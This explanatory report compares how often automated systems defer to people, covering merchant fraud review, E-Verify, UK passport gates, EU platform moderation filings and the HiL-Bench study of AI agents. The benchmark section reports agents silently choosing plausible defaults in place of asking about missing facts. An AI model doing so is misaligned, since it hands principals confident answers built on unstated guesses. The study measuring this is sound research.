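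### How far to trust the answers

Some of the answers are hard to believe. In 2016, more than half of North American merchants reported spending less than 1% of their online revenue on managing fraud. In the worldwide surveys of 2021 and 2022, the typical merchant reported spending 10% or 11%, which would wipe out the profits of many retailers. North American merchants also put the fraud rate at 0.9% of domestic orders in 2016, about a quarter of the latest worldwide figure. Either fraud and spending rose sharply, or the surveys reached very different respondents.

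The respondents' jobs may partly explain the 23-point gap. Visa notes that MRC members in its sample more often work in risk, compliance and operations, while respondents from other large merchants are more often senior managers or IT staff. Someone who runs a review queue probably knows how long it is, while a senior manager may be guessing. The true gap could therefore be smaller, and the members' 3% may be the more reliable number.

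Visa and Cybersource also sell tools that reduce manual review, which gives them a reason to present it as wasteful. Very low review rates advertised by vendors call for even more caution, because vendors choose which customers to count and may refuse orders that another shop would have reviewed. Some also review orders themselves. Cybersource offers merchants the use of its analysts, and a shop that handed over its whole queue could truthfully report that its staff reviewed nothing, even if people still checked just as many orders.

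## Government records: identity and eligibility checks

The merchant surveys depend on respondents' estimates of their own review rates, but the government records every case in E-Verify, the system that many US employers use to check whether new hires may work in the country. E-Verify ran 43.5 million checks in the 2024 fiscal year and confirmed 98.3% of them automatically. It compares what a worker wrote on a form with government records and doesn't use a learned classifier, so its results change only when officials add records or alter the matching rules, or when different workers and employers use it.

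### From a form to a government office

Every new hire in the US fills in Form I-9. An employer that uses E-Verify enters the worker's name, date of birth, Social Security number and citizenship status from the form, plus a document number for noncitizens. Westat's *Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation* (2009), a study for the Department of Homeland Security, describes the next steps. E-Verify compares these details with Social Security Administration records. If the worker claims to be a citizen and everything matches, the employer gets a confirmation at once. For noncitizens, the system also checks the records of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that runs E-Verify.

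Suppose a new hire married last year and never told the Social Security Administration her new name. E-Verify first prompts the employer to check for typing mistakes. If the employer changes nothing, E-Verify issues a mismatch notice (officially a "tentative nonconfirmation"), which the employer must pass on to her. She then has eight working days to contact the right agency, according to the DHS inspector general's audit *USCIS Needs to Improve Its Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification Process* (2021). She can keep working while the agency looks into her case. If she does nothing, the notice becomes final and her employer is supposed to dismiss her. E-Verify therefore refuses by default, unlike Adyen, which accepts a payment if nobody reviews it in time.

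If a noncitizen's details don't match the immigration records, a USCIS employee reviews the case before E-Verify issues a notice. USCIS's *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* estimates that 90% of the final refusals based on immigration records in 2009 went to people who were unauthorised, and that without the staff check the figure would have been 58%. The staff can search up to 12 databases, but they have little discretion and must take any case that calls for common sense to a supervisor, so they seem to improve the results mainly by finding more records.

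The published confirmation rate includes the cases that these employees clear. Between April and June 2008, E-Verify confirmed 95.3% of cases instantly, staff cleared another 1.1%, and 3.6% led to a mismatch notice. USCIS later counted the first two groups together as automatic, because neither the worker nor the employer had to do anything. The deferral rate that quarter was 4.7% if it includes the cases staff cleared and 3.6% if it doesn't. Only about 0.5% of cases went to an agency for a decision after the worker contested a notice.

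Workers pay part of the cost of these reviews. Of the 53 workers who told Westat that resolving a mismatch had cost them something, 25 put the cost at more than $50, including expenses such as transport, childcare or time off work. An agency that doesn't pay these costs may send more notices than Chow's rule would justify.

### Mismatches fell, then rose

The share of cases that led to a mismatch fell from 8% between June 2004 and March 2007 to 2.6% in fiscal 2009, according to *Employment Verification* (Stana, 2011), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress. The table continues the series as shares of all cases. The 2008 row comes from Westat and the 2010 row from USCIS's *Statistics and Reports*. The later rows also use USCIS figures, but taken from secondary sources: Emptrust, a vendor, for 2012; National Immigration Forum's *Error Rates in E-Verify* for 2017; and *E-Verify*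 (Jenks, 2025), congressional testimony by a campaigner for mandatory checks, for the last two rows.

| Fiscal year | Confirmed automatically | Confirmed after a mismatch | Never contested | Contested and refused | Unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April–June 2008 | 96.4% | 0.5% | 3.1% | 0.01% | – |
| 2010 | 98.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.01% | 0.14% |
| 2012 | 98.65% | 0.26% | 0.90% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
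| 2017 | 98.9% | 0.15% | 0.93%, including unresolved | 0.01% | – |
| 2024 | 98.32% | 0.17% | 0.54% | 0.02% | 0.95% |
| First half of 2025 | 97.8% | 0.19% | 0.52% | 0.03% | 1.46% |

The mismatch rate fell to 1.1% in 2017, then rose to 1.7% in 2024 and 2.2% in early 2025. But one part of it, the share of workers confirmed as authorised after a mismatch, does look like a plateau. That share fell by more than two-thirds between 2008 and 2017, and has stayed between 0.15% and 0.19% in the three most recent periods. People keep marrying, changing their names and becoming citizens without telling every agency, so new mismatches replace the ones that officials resolve.

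Nearly all of the rise since 2017 is among workers whom E-Verify never confirmed. Most of them are now counted as "unresolved", which includes cases that the employer closed as "self-terminated", presumably because the worker left, and cases still awaiting action. Delay probably explains little of the 2025 figure, because Jenks gives the position in late September, almost six months after the period ended, and workers have only eight working days to contest. The rise could reflect more unauthorised applicants, more expired work permits, or new kinds of employer joining the system, and the totals are consistent with any of these.

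### How much of the residue is correct refusal?

In fiscal 2009, mismatch notices were issued for about 211,000 new hires. About 22,000 later proved they were authorised to work, and the other 189,000 received a final refusal. Stana reports that USCIS couldn't determine how many of the 189,000 were unauthorised, how many had chosen not to contest, and how many had never heard about the notice from their employer.

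The accuracy evaluation estimates that 94% of that year's final refusals went to unauthorised workers. If so, roughly 11,000 authorised workers were wrongly refused, and about five in six mismatch notices went to unauthorised workers. In most of E-Verify's residue, therefore, the system had already reached the right answer, and the notice gave the worker a chance to prove it wrong. The camera order that scored 68 was different, because more investigation might have led to either answer.

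The 94% comes from a model, and the model's weakest assumption is probably how often employers tell workers about a mismatch. In Westat's 2008 survey, 98% of employers said they always did. But when researchers visited 108 employers, more than half lacked copies of the notices for most of the affected workers. Westat's model assumed that between 20% and 40% of authorised workers never heard about their mismatch. According to the USCIS evaluation, telling all of them about the mismatch and how to contest it would have raised the 94% to 99%, preventing most of the wrongful refusals without changing the number of mismatches.

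In 2017, workers won 94% of the E-Verify contests that reached a decision. That figure overstates how often E-Verify's notices are wrong, because the workers who contest are mostly those who know that they can win. The same selection bias affects any automated system whose operators measure its errors by counting successful appeals.

People also disagree about what counts as an error. USCIS doesn't consider a mismatch notice wrong if the worker later clears it, because the data didn't match. That is reasonable for testing the matching software, but the notice was still a false alarm for the newly married worker who has to visit a government office.

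### Adding the naturalisation records

The Social Security Administration often doesn't know that an immigrant has become a citizen, because many new citizens don't realise they should report it. Before May 2008, a naturalised citizen with an out-of-date Social Security record would get a mismatch notice even if USCIS had proof of citizenship in its own files. On 5 May 2008, E-Verify began checking those files automatically before issuing a notice.

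The change is close to a natural experiment on missing information because it began on a definite date and affected only some workers. Westat measured its effect by the share who received a notice among workers whom E-Verify eventually confirmed.

| Group | January–March 2008 | April–June 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens born abroad | 7.0% | 3.2% |
| Citizens born in the US | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Everyone claiming to be a citizen | 0.5% before the check | 0.2% after it began |

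The rate for foreign-born citizens had been at least 6.2% in every quarter since the start of 2006 before it fell to 3.2%. That fall understates the effect of the new check, which ran for only eight of the quarter's thirteen weeks. If the rate stayed at 7% until 5 May, it must have averaged about 1% afterwards.

Another change that month let these workers phone USCIS instead of visiting a Social Security office, and USCIS (2009) reports that more than 90% of those who phoned were cleared. The phone option probably didn't cause the fall, because making it easier to contest a mismatch would have helped more authorised workers clear theirs, which would have raised the measured rate.

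Over the first eight weeks, 11,100 citizenship claims that Social Security couldn't confirm went to the new check, which cleared 6,100 of them. Westat's estimates imply that without the check, about 3,250 of those workers would have contested a notice and won, and about 2,900 would have received a final refusal. The total mismatch rate among people claiming citizenship fell from an estimated 2.0% to 1.4%. USCIS reports that citizenship-related mismatches fell by about 39%, while Westat's counts imply 55%, perhaps because the two figures cover different periods or kinds of case.

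The extra records also led to new mistakes. Westat estimates that about 1,400 of the 6,100 workers were unauthorised people using a naturalised citizen's identity, although the number could be between 300 and 1,900. Before the change, their false claims would have conflicted with the same outdated records as the true ones. If all 1,400 would otherwise have been refused, the new check correctly confirmed about 1,500 workers who would have been wrongly refused, and wrongly confirmed about 1,400 who would have been correctly refused. It also spared thousands of people from having to contest a mismatch. The mismatch rate would have fallen by the same amount if every newly cleared worker had been an impostor.

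In February 2009, USCIS added passport records. These could help much less, since under 10% of workers who claim citizenship show a passport when hired. The share of confirmed citizens who first received a notice was 0.2% both soon after the naturalisation check began and two years later, so any effect of the passport records is too small to see in the rounded figures. USCIS's electronic files still lacked most naturalisations from before the mid-1990s, as well as people who became citizens as children when a parent naturalised.

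Wrongful mismatches among noncitizens didn't fall overall. The rate was 1.5% in spring 2005 and 2.0% in spring 2010, with large swings in between. Noncitizens' immigration status can change several times, and some records took weeks to reach the databases. Records of past events, such as naturalisations, can become more complete every year, but a database of people's current status has to be updated continually just to stay as accurate as it was.

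New databases explain only a small part of the fall from 8% to 2.6%. The naturalisation check clearly reduced mismatches in the group whose information had been missing, but it lowered the rate among citizens by about 0.6 points, roughly a tenth of the total fall. The prompt to look for typing mistakes, introduced in September 2007, also helped. Wrongful mismatches fell by 0.14 points between that quarter and the next, compared with 0.07 a year earlier, though a new case-tracking system arrived two weeks after the prompt and could have affected the figures. The share of noncitizens among the workers checked was also falling, which may explain some of the remaining improvement.

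### Errors that nobody contests

An unauthorised worker who borrows a real person's name and Social Security number usually passes E-Verify, and has no reason to complain. Westat estimates that 54% of unauthorised workers passed in spring 2008, with a plausible range of 37% to 64%. In its central estimate, 6.2% of all cases involved unauthorised workers, so a perfect system would have flagged that share instead of the 3.6% actually flagged. E-Verify's mismatch rate was low partly because it missed so many unauthorised workers, and a better identity check would have raised the rate.

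Software faults can also lower the rate without anyone noticing. The inspector general found that in fiscal 2019 E-Verify confirmed about 280,000 noncitizens without prompting the employer to compare their photographs, because it couldn't find their documents. These cases should have gone to USCIS staff, which would have added about 0.7 percentage points to the share of all cases that people reviewed. E-Verify also confirmed 613,000 people without checking their driving licences against state records, because of faults that went undetected for at least a year until the auditors found them.

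At least one limit on manual review was deliberate. When E-Verify can't find a noncitizen's document, it compares biographical details and produces a match score from 0 to 99, its closest equivalent to a classifier's confidence. USCIS planned to confirm anyone who scored 70 or more, but managers lowered the threshold to 50 because they wanted fewer manual cases and faster answers. DHS OIG found no policy or system document that recorded this threshold. For six months the software also applied it inconsistently, confirming about 2,900 people who scored below 50, more than 2,700 of whom scored zero.

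E-Verify's counts are complete, so a change of 0.1 points, which represents more than 40,000 people a year, can't be sampling error, as it could be in a survey of a thousand merchants. But the counts cover only employers that take part, and Migration Information Source describes the programme as mostly voluntary. They also show outcomes without showing what caused them. The best evidence on causes comes from Westat, whose researchers visited employers, read personnel files and interviewed workers. Auditors who traced individual cases through the software provide the best evidence on hidden faults.

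### Passport gates at airports

The automatic gates at British airports use a learned model for part of the job. Dann, writing as chief operating officer of Border Force, says the gates compare a traveller's face with the image held in the passport and run biographical and security checks. Passengers who don't get through go to an officer.

Many of the reasons for an eGate referral are unrelated to face matching. The government's guidance, *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, updated in November 2026, lists questions about a traveller's document, nationality, identity, eligibility to enter, or digital permission, such as an electronic travel authorisation or an eVisa. A gate with a perfect face matcher would still refer someone who lacked the right permission. According to the guidance, national security sometimes prevents Border Force from explaining a referral in detail.

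The referral rate is much harder to establish than E-Verify's mismatch rate. When Economy Class and Beyond (2019), a travel blog, requested the figures under freedom-of-information law, the border authorities released the number of passengers using the gates but withheld how many the gates accepted or rejected, arguing that disclosure could hamper crime prevention and immigration control. This is plausible, since knowing how often the gates stop people could help smugglers.

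Craig (2019), in *Beards and plastic surgery among the factors affecting e-passport gates*, reports an estimate that more than half a million passengers arriving in the UK failed the checks in a year. The estimate appears in an article about research by a contact-lens retailer, not in an official audit. Half a million failures would be 1% of 50 million passages or 5% of 10 million, so the failure rate can't be calculated without a count of everyone who used the gates over the same period. The article blames beards, piercings and changes in weight, but the total doesn't separate failures due to appearance from those due to the security checks.

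The referral rate also doesn't measure all of the human work. ICIBI's *A re-inspection of ePassport gates*, a report by the independent inspector of UK borders, has separate chapters on the roving officer, the referrals officer and the monitoring officer. Only one of these jobs is named after referrals, so halving the referral rate might not halve the staff. Border Force was also asked to give local teams better data on why the gates refer passengers. The Home Office accepted this and says it has built a system that extracts live data from all ports. Officials could use this data to compare referrals before and after a new face-matching model or permission rule, much as Westat did with the naturalisation records.

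## Platform transparency reports: content moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media companies to publish hundreds of figures about content moderation every six months. These figures show how much of the removal work software does, but not what share of posts reaches a human reviewer. British border officials similarly won't reveal how often passport gates refer travellers to an officer. Meta changed its moderation policy in January 2025, and its filings from before and after the change help to show what keeps human reviewers involved.

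### From a post to a decision

Suppose someone comments "Back to the zoo with you" under a photo on Facebook. If the man in the photo is a zookeeper at the end of his holiday, this is a joke between friends. If he is a Black footballer, it is probably racist abuse.

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how Facebook handles such a comment. Limits on posting speed block bots, and matching software looks for copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules. AI models estimate how likely the comment is to break a rule. Depending on the result, the software leaves it alone, shows it to fewer people, removes it or sends it to a reviewer. Meta prioritises severe and fast-spreading posts for review, so the comment is more likely to reach a person if many people are about to see it. This fits Chow's rule, since a mistake about a widely seen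 post does more harm.

Users can also report the comment, and reviewers handle both these reports and the comments the software selects. The comment's author can appeal if Meta removes it, and the person who reported it can appeal if Meta leaves it up. Either of them may then be able to go to an independent dispute body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six platforms and accepts disputes about posts left up as well as posts removed (*Transparency Report*, 2026). An appeal against an automated removal isn't a deferral, because the software has already decided.

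### What the filings report

The table covers Facebook, TikTok and YouTube in the EU. The 2024 figures come from Meta (2024) for Facebook and Euronews (2024) for TikTok. Later TikTok figures come from TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) and Social Media Today, and YouTube's come from Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) provides the error rates and YouTube's total for the second half of 2025. YouTube's totals include other restrictions, such as age limits.

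| Platform and period | Removals (millions) | By software | By people | Stated error rate of automation | Appeals upheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook, April–September 2024 | 49.4 | 46.8 (95%) | 2.6 | 7.5% | 25% |
| Facebook, January–June 2025 | 23.8 | 19.3 (81%) | 4.5 | 4.1% | 35% |
| Facebook, July–December 2025 | – | – | – | 4% | – |
| TikTok, January–June 2024 | 19 | – | – | 0.9% | – |
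| TikTok, January–June 2025 | 27.8 | – | – | 0.8% | – |
| TikTok, July–December 2025 | – | 93.8% | 6.2% | 2.4% | – |
| TikTok, January–June 2026 | 104 | 97.9 (94.1%) | 6.1 | – | – |
| YouTube, January–June 2025 | 52.6 | – | – | – | – |
| YouTube, July–December 2025 | 30.0 | – | – | 14% | – |

TikTok's removals nearly quadrupled between early 2025 and early 2026, and its reported error rate tripled in the second half of 2025. A change in what TikTok counts probably explains much of this. The European Commission standardised the reports from July 2025, and platforms published the first in the new format in February 2026. Facebook's total is also hard to interpret, because about 36 million of its 2024 removals don't belong to any listed category.

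The error rates also measure different things. Facebook's first two are overturn rates, the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed, so they exclude uncorrected mistakes. The 4.1% also covers Instagram and apparently includes tens of millions of closed accounts. In early 2025, the overturn rate for ordinary Facebook posts was above 4.1% in every EU language, ranging from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese.

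For the second half of 2025, the table uses precision, the share of automated removals that were correct. Platforms also report accuracy, which is nearly useless when violations are rare. If one post in a hundred breaks a rule, software that removes nothing is 99% accurate. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for user content, but its software caught only 0.15% of violations (its recall). Recall may be this low because YouTube counted only the videos that software removed without a person confirming the decision.

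TikTok's stated recall was 93.8%. According to Social Media Today, its software also made 93.8% of removals without human review. TikTok may have calculated recall by dividing automated removals by all removals, which would leave out every violation that nobody found.

Appeals are hard to interpret too, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed under the Act. On Google Shopping, sellers appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated actions and won 71% of the appeals that Google closed. The process can also discourage people from appealing. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes a preliminary finding that Meta's routes for reporting illegal content and challenging decisions don't comply with the Act.

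The Commission's public database doesn't resolve these problems. Trujillo and colleagues compared it with the companies' own reports and found that Facebook and Instagram had marked no decisions in it as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, even though it had supposedly made them on the day the content appeared. The database's figure of 43% for fully automated decisions is therefore probably too low.

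### How many posts do people review?

Removal figures don't include reviews in which a moderator checks the context and leaves the content up. Such reviews must be common. People made about 6.1 million of TikTok's EU removals in the first half of 2026, and TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region. That is about 13 removals per moderator per working day, and moderators surely look at many more posts than that.

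TikTok's worldwide figures allow a rough estimate of the share of uploads that people review. Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* gives 204.5 million removed videos for that quarter, or about 0.7% of uploads, which implies roughly 29 billion uploads. Software removed 186.6 million of the videos and people removed the other 17.9 million, or 0.06% of uploads. The share that people reviewed is at least this high, because the figure omits videos they reviewed and left up.

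The number of moderators gives a rough maximum for the share of uploads that people review. If each EU moderator reviewed one post a minute for eight hours every working day, they would together review about 225 million in six months. If TikTok removes the same share of uploads in the EU as elsewhere, its 104 million removals imply about 15 billion uploads, of which moderators could have reviewed at most 1.5%. The true share is probably between 0.06% and 1.5%, and the deferral rate is lower still, because some posts reach moderators only after software has taken no action and a user has complained.

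Legal notices allow a better estimate. Under Article 16 of the Act, anyone can notify a platform of content they consider illegal, and the platforms report how they process these notices. The table covers the first half of 2025.

| Service | Notices | Processed without a person | Deferral rate, as a share of notices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 653,888 | None | 100% |
| YouTube | 741,820 | 221,631 | 70% |
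| Google Maps | 935,387 | 616,632 | 34% |

Facebook's deferral rate was also 100% in 2024, when it received 22% fewer notices. The only shortcut Meta describes is applying the original human decision to duplicates. A better model wouldn't change the rate unless Meta changed this procedure, so a business threshold sets the rate.

The mix of notices explains some of the difference between services. More than half of YouTube's notices concerned copyright, and Google is willing to automate requests from senders with a good record. But Google Maps processes most of its notices automatically even though nearly all of them allege defamation, which seems poorly suited to automation because someone has to know whether the claim is true.

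Google may keep its deferral rate low by granting nearly every request. Maps took about 934,000 actions on 935,000 notices, although one notice can lead to several actions. Facebook removed or restricted content after only 16% of its defamation notices. Google reports that appeals changed 0.26% of its automated decisions on allegedly defamatory reviews, but that figure may miss some wrong decisions because reviewers may not bother to appeal. A service can defer fewer cases by accepting complaints by default, as a shop can by refusing more customers.

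### When reviewers disagree

Two reviewers might disagree about the zoo comment because only one recognises the footballer. A caption could settle that factual disagreement. Or both might know that the man is a zookeeper but disagree about whether the rules allow friends to compare each other to animals. Neither more information about the photo nor a better model would settle that.

If seven out of ten reviewers would remove a comment and three would keep it, no answer can match more than 70% of them. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues measured how much such disagreement lowers a classifier's score on comments that several crowd workers had labelled for toxicity. They estimated how consistent each worker was, to separate lasting opinions from careless answers, and then compared the classifier's predictions with each worker's opinion instead of a combined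 label. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

Writing a rule down may not help people agree much more on how to apply it. In a 2016 experiment with tweets about the refugee crisis in Europe, Björn Ross and colleagues showed a definition of hate speech to one group of participants and not to another. Those who saw the definition gave answers closer to it, but they agreed with one another no more than the other group did, and agreement was very low overall. Professional moderators get weeks of training and much more detailed rules, so they probably agree more often than these volunteers did.

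Training can noticeably change how reviewers label content. In late 2025, Meta's estimate of the share of Instagram views that went to content breaking its nudity rules rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and review procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. The measured rate rose by about half with no evidence that users were posting more nudity. A model trained on the earlier labels would appear less accurate when tested against the new ones.

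Google Maps reports that its automated moderation is 88% accurate, based on a random sample in which it treats human judgments as correct. If 5% of those judgments were wrong, a perfect model would score 95%, so reviewer error may account for some of the 12-point shortfall.

Outside reviewers also often disagree with the platforms. Independent dispute bodies sent Facebook 491 decisions in the first half of 2025 and reversed Facebook's position in 295 of them (60%). Meta implemented the decisions in only 32% of disputes, so in at least some cases the two sides seem to have still disagreed after a second examination. However, these were only a few hundred disputes that users cared enough to pursue, out of millions of removals.

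Facebook's ordinary appeals suggest that disagreement about the rules isn't the main reason human reviewers handle hate speech. In early 2025, Meta restored posts after 12% of appeals over hateful conduct and 55% of appeals over nudity, even though software removed most of the nudity and people removed about half of the hateful posts. The comparison is weak because different people appeal in each category. But sending a post to one reviewer couldn't settle a disagreement about the rule anyway, so Meta would have to ask several reviewers or rewrite the rule.

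### Context, language and evasion

Google says it needs human reviewers mostly because algorithms lack context. They can't always distinguish terrorist propaganda from human rights footage, or hate speech from provocative comedy. Facebook's 2024 removals fit this explanation. Software made 98% of spam removals and 95% of nudity removals, but 82% for hate speech and 56% for bullying, where much depends on who is speaking to whom.

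The platform already has some of that context. Facebook may know that the zookeeper and the commenter have been friends for ten years, and a model given this fact could be more confident about the joke. Local knowledge is harder to supply. *Trading nuance for scale?*, an analysis of 439 million moderation decisions, found that platforms enforce the vast majority automatically and uniformly across Europe. Platforms that moderate this way can easily misjudge a phrase that is abusive only in one country or only in the week of an election.

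Software also seems to do worse in some smaller languages. On Google Maps, its accuracy was 93% in English but 76% in Irish and 72% in Maltese. Facebook's overturn rates seem to contradict this, since Meta reversed 6.3% of automated removals in Irish and 10.7% in English. But Meta lists no Irish-speaking reviewers, so the Irish rate may be lower only because fewer people could notice mistakes. Google's figures are more convincing because human evaluators checked a random sample.

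The filings contain much less evidence about slang and evasion. Users invent spellings and code words, such as "unalive" for "kill", that older training data won't contain. Meta removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, including 8% that it removed only after someone reported them. In one three-month period, it also removed 344,000 ads for apps that create fake nude images. These counts show that adversaries keep trying, but not how many of the posts the model sent to a reviewer because they differed from its training data.

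On YouTube, the share of views that went to rule-breaking videos rose from 0.10–0.12% in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.14–0.15% in the second. Successful evasion could have caused this, but so could new rules or stricter labelling. A video that the software wrongly passes as acceptable does not add to the deferral rate, just as a borrowed identity that passes E-Verify does not.

### Meta's policy change

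In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech. For less serious violations, it would mostly wait for users to report posts instead of searching for them automatically, and it would raise the confidence threshold for automated removal. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* later described this as a more targeted use of automated systems. The table compares Facebook's EU removals in April–September 2024 with those in January–June 2025.

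| Category | Automated, 2024 | Automated, 2025 | Removed by people, 2024 | Removed by people, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam | 98% | 99% | 131,000 | 62,000 |
| Adult nudity | 95% | 94% | 121,000 | 185,000 |
| Hate speech | 82% | 49% | 202,000 | 470,000 |
| Violence and incitement | 75% | 11% | 140,000 | 607,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 56% | 15% | 407,000 | 1,156,000 |

In the last three categories combined, software removed 61% fewer posts than in the earlier period, and people removed three times as many. Facebook's automated demotions of bullying posts, which reduce how many people see them, also fell from 311,000 to 2,000. The policy change is by far the most likely cause, because Meta's models can't have become that much worse in a few months and bullying didn't start requiring more context. The comparison is imperfect because Meta also redefined some categories ("hate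 speech" became "hateful conduct") and the two periods are three months apart.

This was mainly a change in a business threshold, and it affected the share of removals made by people more than any change in these filings that can be traced to better models. In violence and incitement, that share rose from 25% to 89%. Facebook's software had made three-quarters of these removals the year before, so the 89% figure doesn't show that threats are too subtle for software.

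A policy change also causes distribution shift, even if users post the same things as before. When Meta decides to allow a type of insult, its old examples of that insult have the wrong label. A model trained on them will remove posts that are now allowed, with high confidence, until Meta retrains it or raises its threshold.

Between the two filings, the number of moderators Meta listed for EU languages on Facebook and Instagram rose from about 5,500 to 7,900, while its global pool of reviewers for material that needs no particular language, such as nudity, shrank from 5,400 to 4,600. Instagram may have responded differently from Facebook. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, from the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science, cites a study by Digitalt Ansvar which found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 because of its policy changes.

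### Replacing reviewers with language models

Meta's EU moderators fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to 5,900 in its next filing, according to Social Media Today, which links the cut to Meta's plans to replace moderators with AI. Meta reported in March that it was beginning to deploy "more advanced" AI systems for enforcement after testing them in 2025. TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* describes a pilot of large language models to improve accuracy and speed. TikTok's EU moderators fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in its latest filing.

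There is little measured evidence so far. The automated share of TikTok's removals rose only from 93.8% to 94.1% between the last two half-years. TikTok added 64 moderators over the same period, so its big staff cuts came earlier. Meta's March report gives no separate error rate for the new systems. It puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything posted on Facebook and Instagram, but 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts in a quarter would still be hundreds of millions.

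Meta also plans to use AI to help measure how much harmful content remains on its platforms, which may make later results harder to judge. If similar models remove the posts and grade the samples, a mistake that both make will not show up in the statistics. For example, both could classify the zoo comment as harmless. Meta would need people to keep labelling a random sample, ideally with several reviewers per post, to find out whether the new systems are better than the staff they replace.

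The staff cuts don't show that the deferral rate has fallen by the same proportion, because reviewers may also have had less to do as reports declined. On Facebook, reports of bullying fell by about 30% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and reports of hate speech fell by 19%. To separate the effect of fewer reports from that of a lower deferral rate, Meta would have to publish how many posts its reviewers examined in each half-year, including the ones they left up, and how many of all the examined posts were flagged by software instead of users.

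## Controlled tests of when AI agents ask for help

Researchers who test AI agents can count every escalation because they set the tasks themselves, whereas Meta doesn't publish how many posts its moderators examine. The researchers remove a fact the agent needs, give it a way to ask a person, and record whether it asks or guesses. They can also count the questions the agent should have asked but didn't, which a company can't do from its own logs.

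### Gaps that the agent has to find

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to count the "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database. The database records how long each stop took, but neither it nor its documentation defines "quick". The agent can ask the analyst, or it can choose a cut-off of 25 seconds and return a number that looks reasonable.

The undefined pit stop is one of the gaps in HiL-Bench, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, introduced in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks from existing benchmarks and planted three to five gaps in each, 1,131 in all. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary fact is missing. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about "countries in the Middle East", which different people would list differently. The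 other 22% are contradictions, as when a question about schools in northern California names schools in southern California.

The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human. A language model plays the human, using a list of the gaps in the task and their answers. It answers only questions that target one of these gaps and replies "irrelevant question" to any others. Each question can fill at most one gap. The annotators rejected any gap that an experienced programmer could fill by guessing, such as retrying three times after a failure, and removed the answers from everything the agent could read. They kept only tasks that reference models passed at most 5% of the time without the tool.

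Most of the gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description and the ask_human tool. A system that decides whether to defer by reading the incoming request, as a classifier does, would miss most of the gaps.

HiL-Bench scores the questions by precision, the share that target a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent fills by asking. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

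Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to fill four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, whereas the ordinary average of the two is 44%.

### Few tasks solved, for different reasons

The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three tries. For the "full information" column, the researchers supplied all the missing information in advance.

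| Tasks and model | Full information | Could ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
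| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

The models could do most of this work when they had the facts, so Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models lack judgment about when to ask. That seems right, but the pass rates make their judgment look worse than it is, because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. An agent that finds each gap 61% of the time would find all four gaps in a task in about 14% of tries. It would do so at least once in three tries about 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's 39%. To find all four in 90% of tries, an agent would need to find each gap about 97% of the time.

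On identical database tasks, Gemini asked more than six times as many questions as GPT-5.3-Codex, so the difference must come from the models rather than the difficulty of the tasks. Neither approach worked well, since GPT-5.3-Codex missed 86% of the gaps and about four of Gemini's 6.6 questions per task were irrelevant. However, a real colleague might have found something useful in a vague question that the simulated one rejected.

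All four models missed most of the gaps in the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much general engineering practice that they always have a plausible default, even when it is wrong for the task. Database tasks depend more on a company's own definitions, so a missing one is easier to notice.

GPT-5.3-Codex asked one question per database task, while an agent that found every gap and wasted no questions would ask about four. Better judgment would therefore raise its escalation rate, so if a company upgrades its agent and sees more questions, the new model isn't necessarily worse.

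### Newer models

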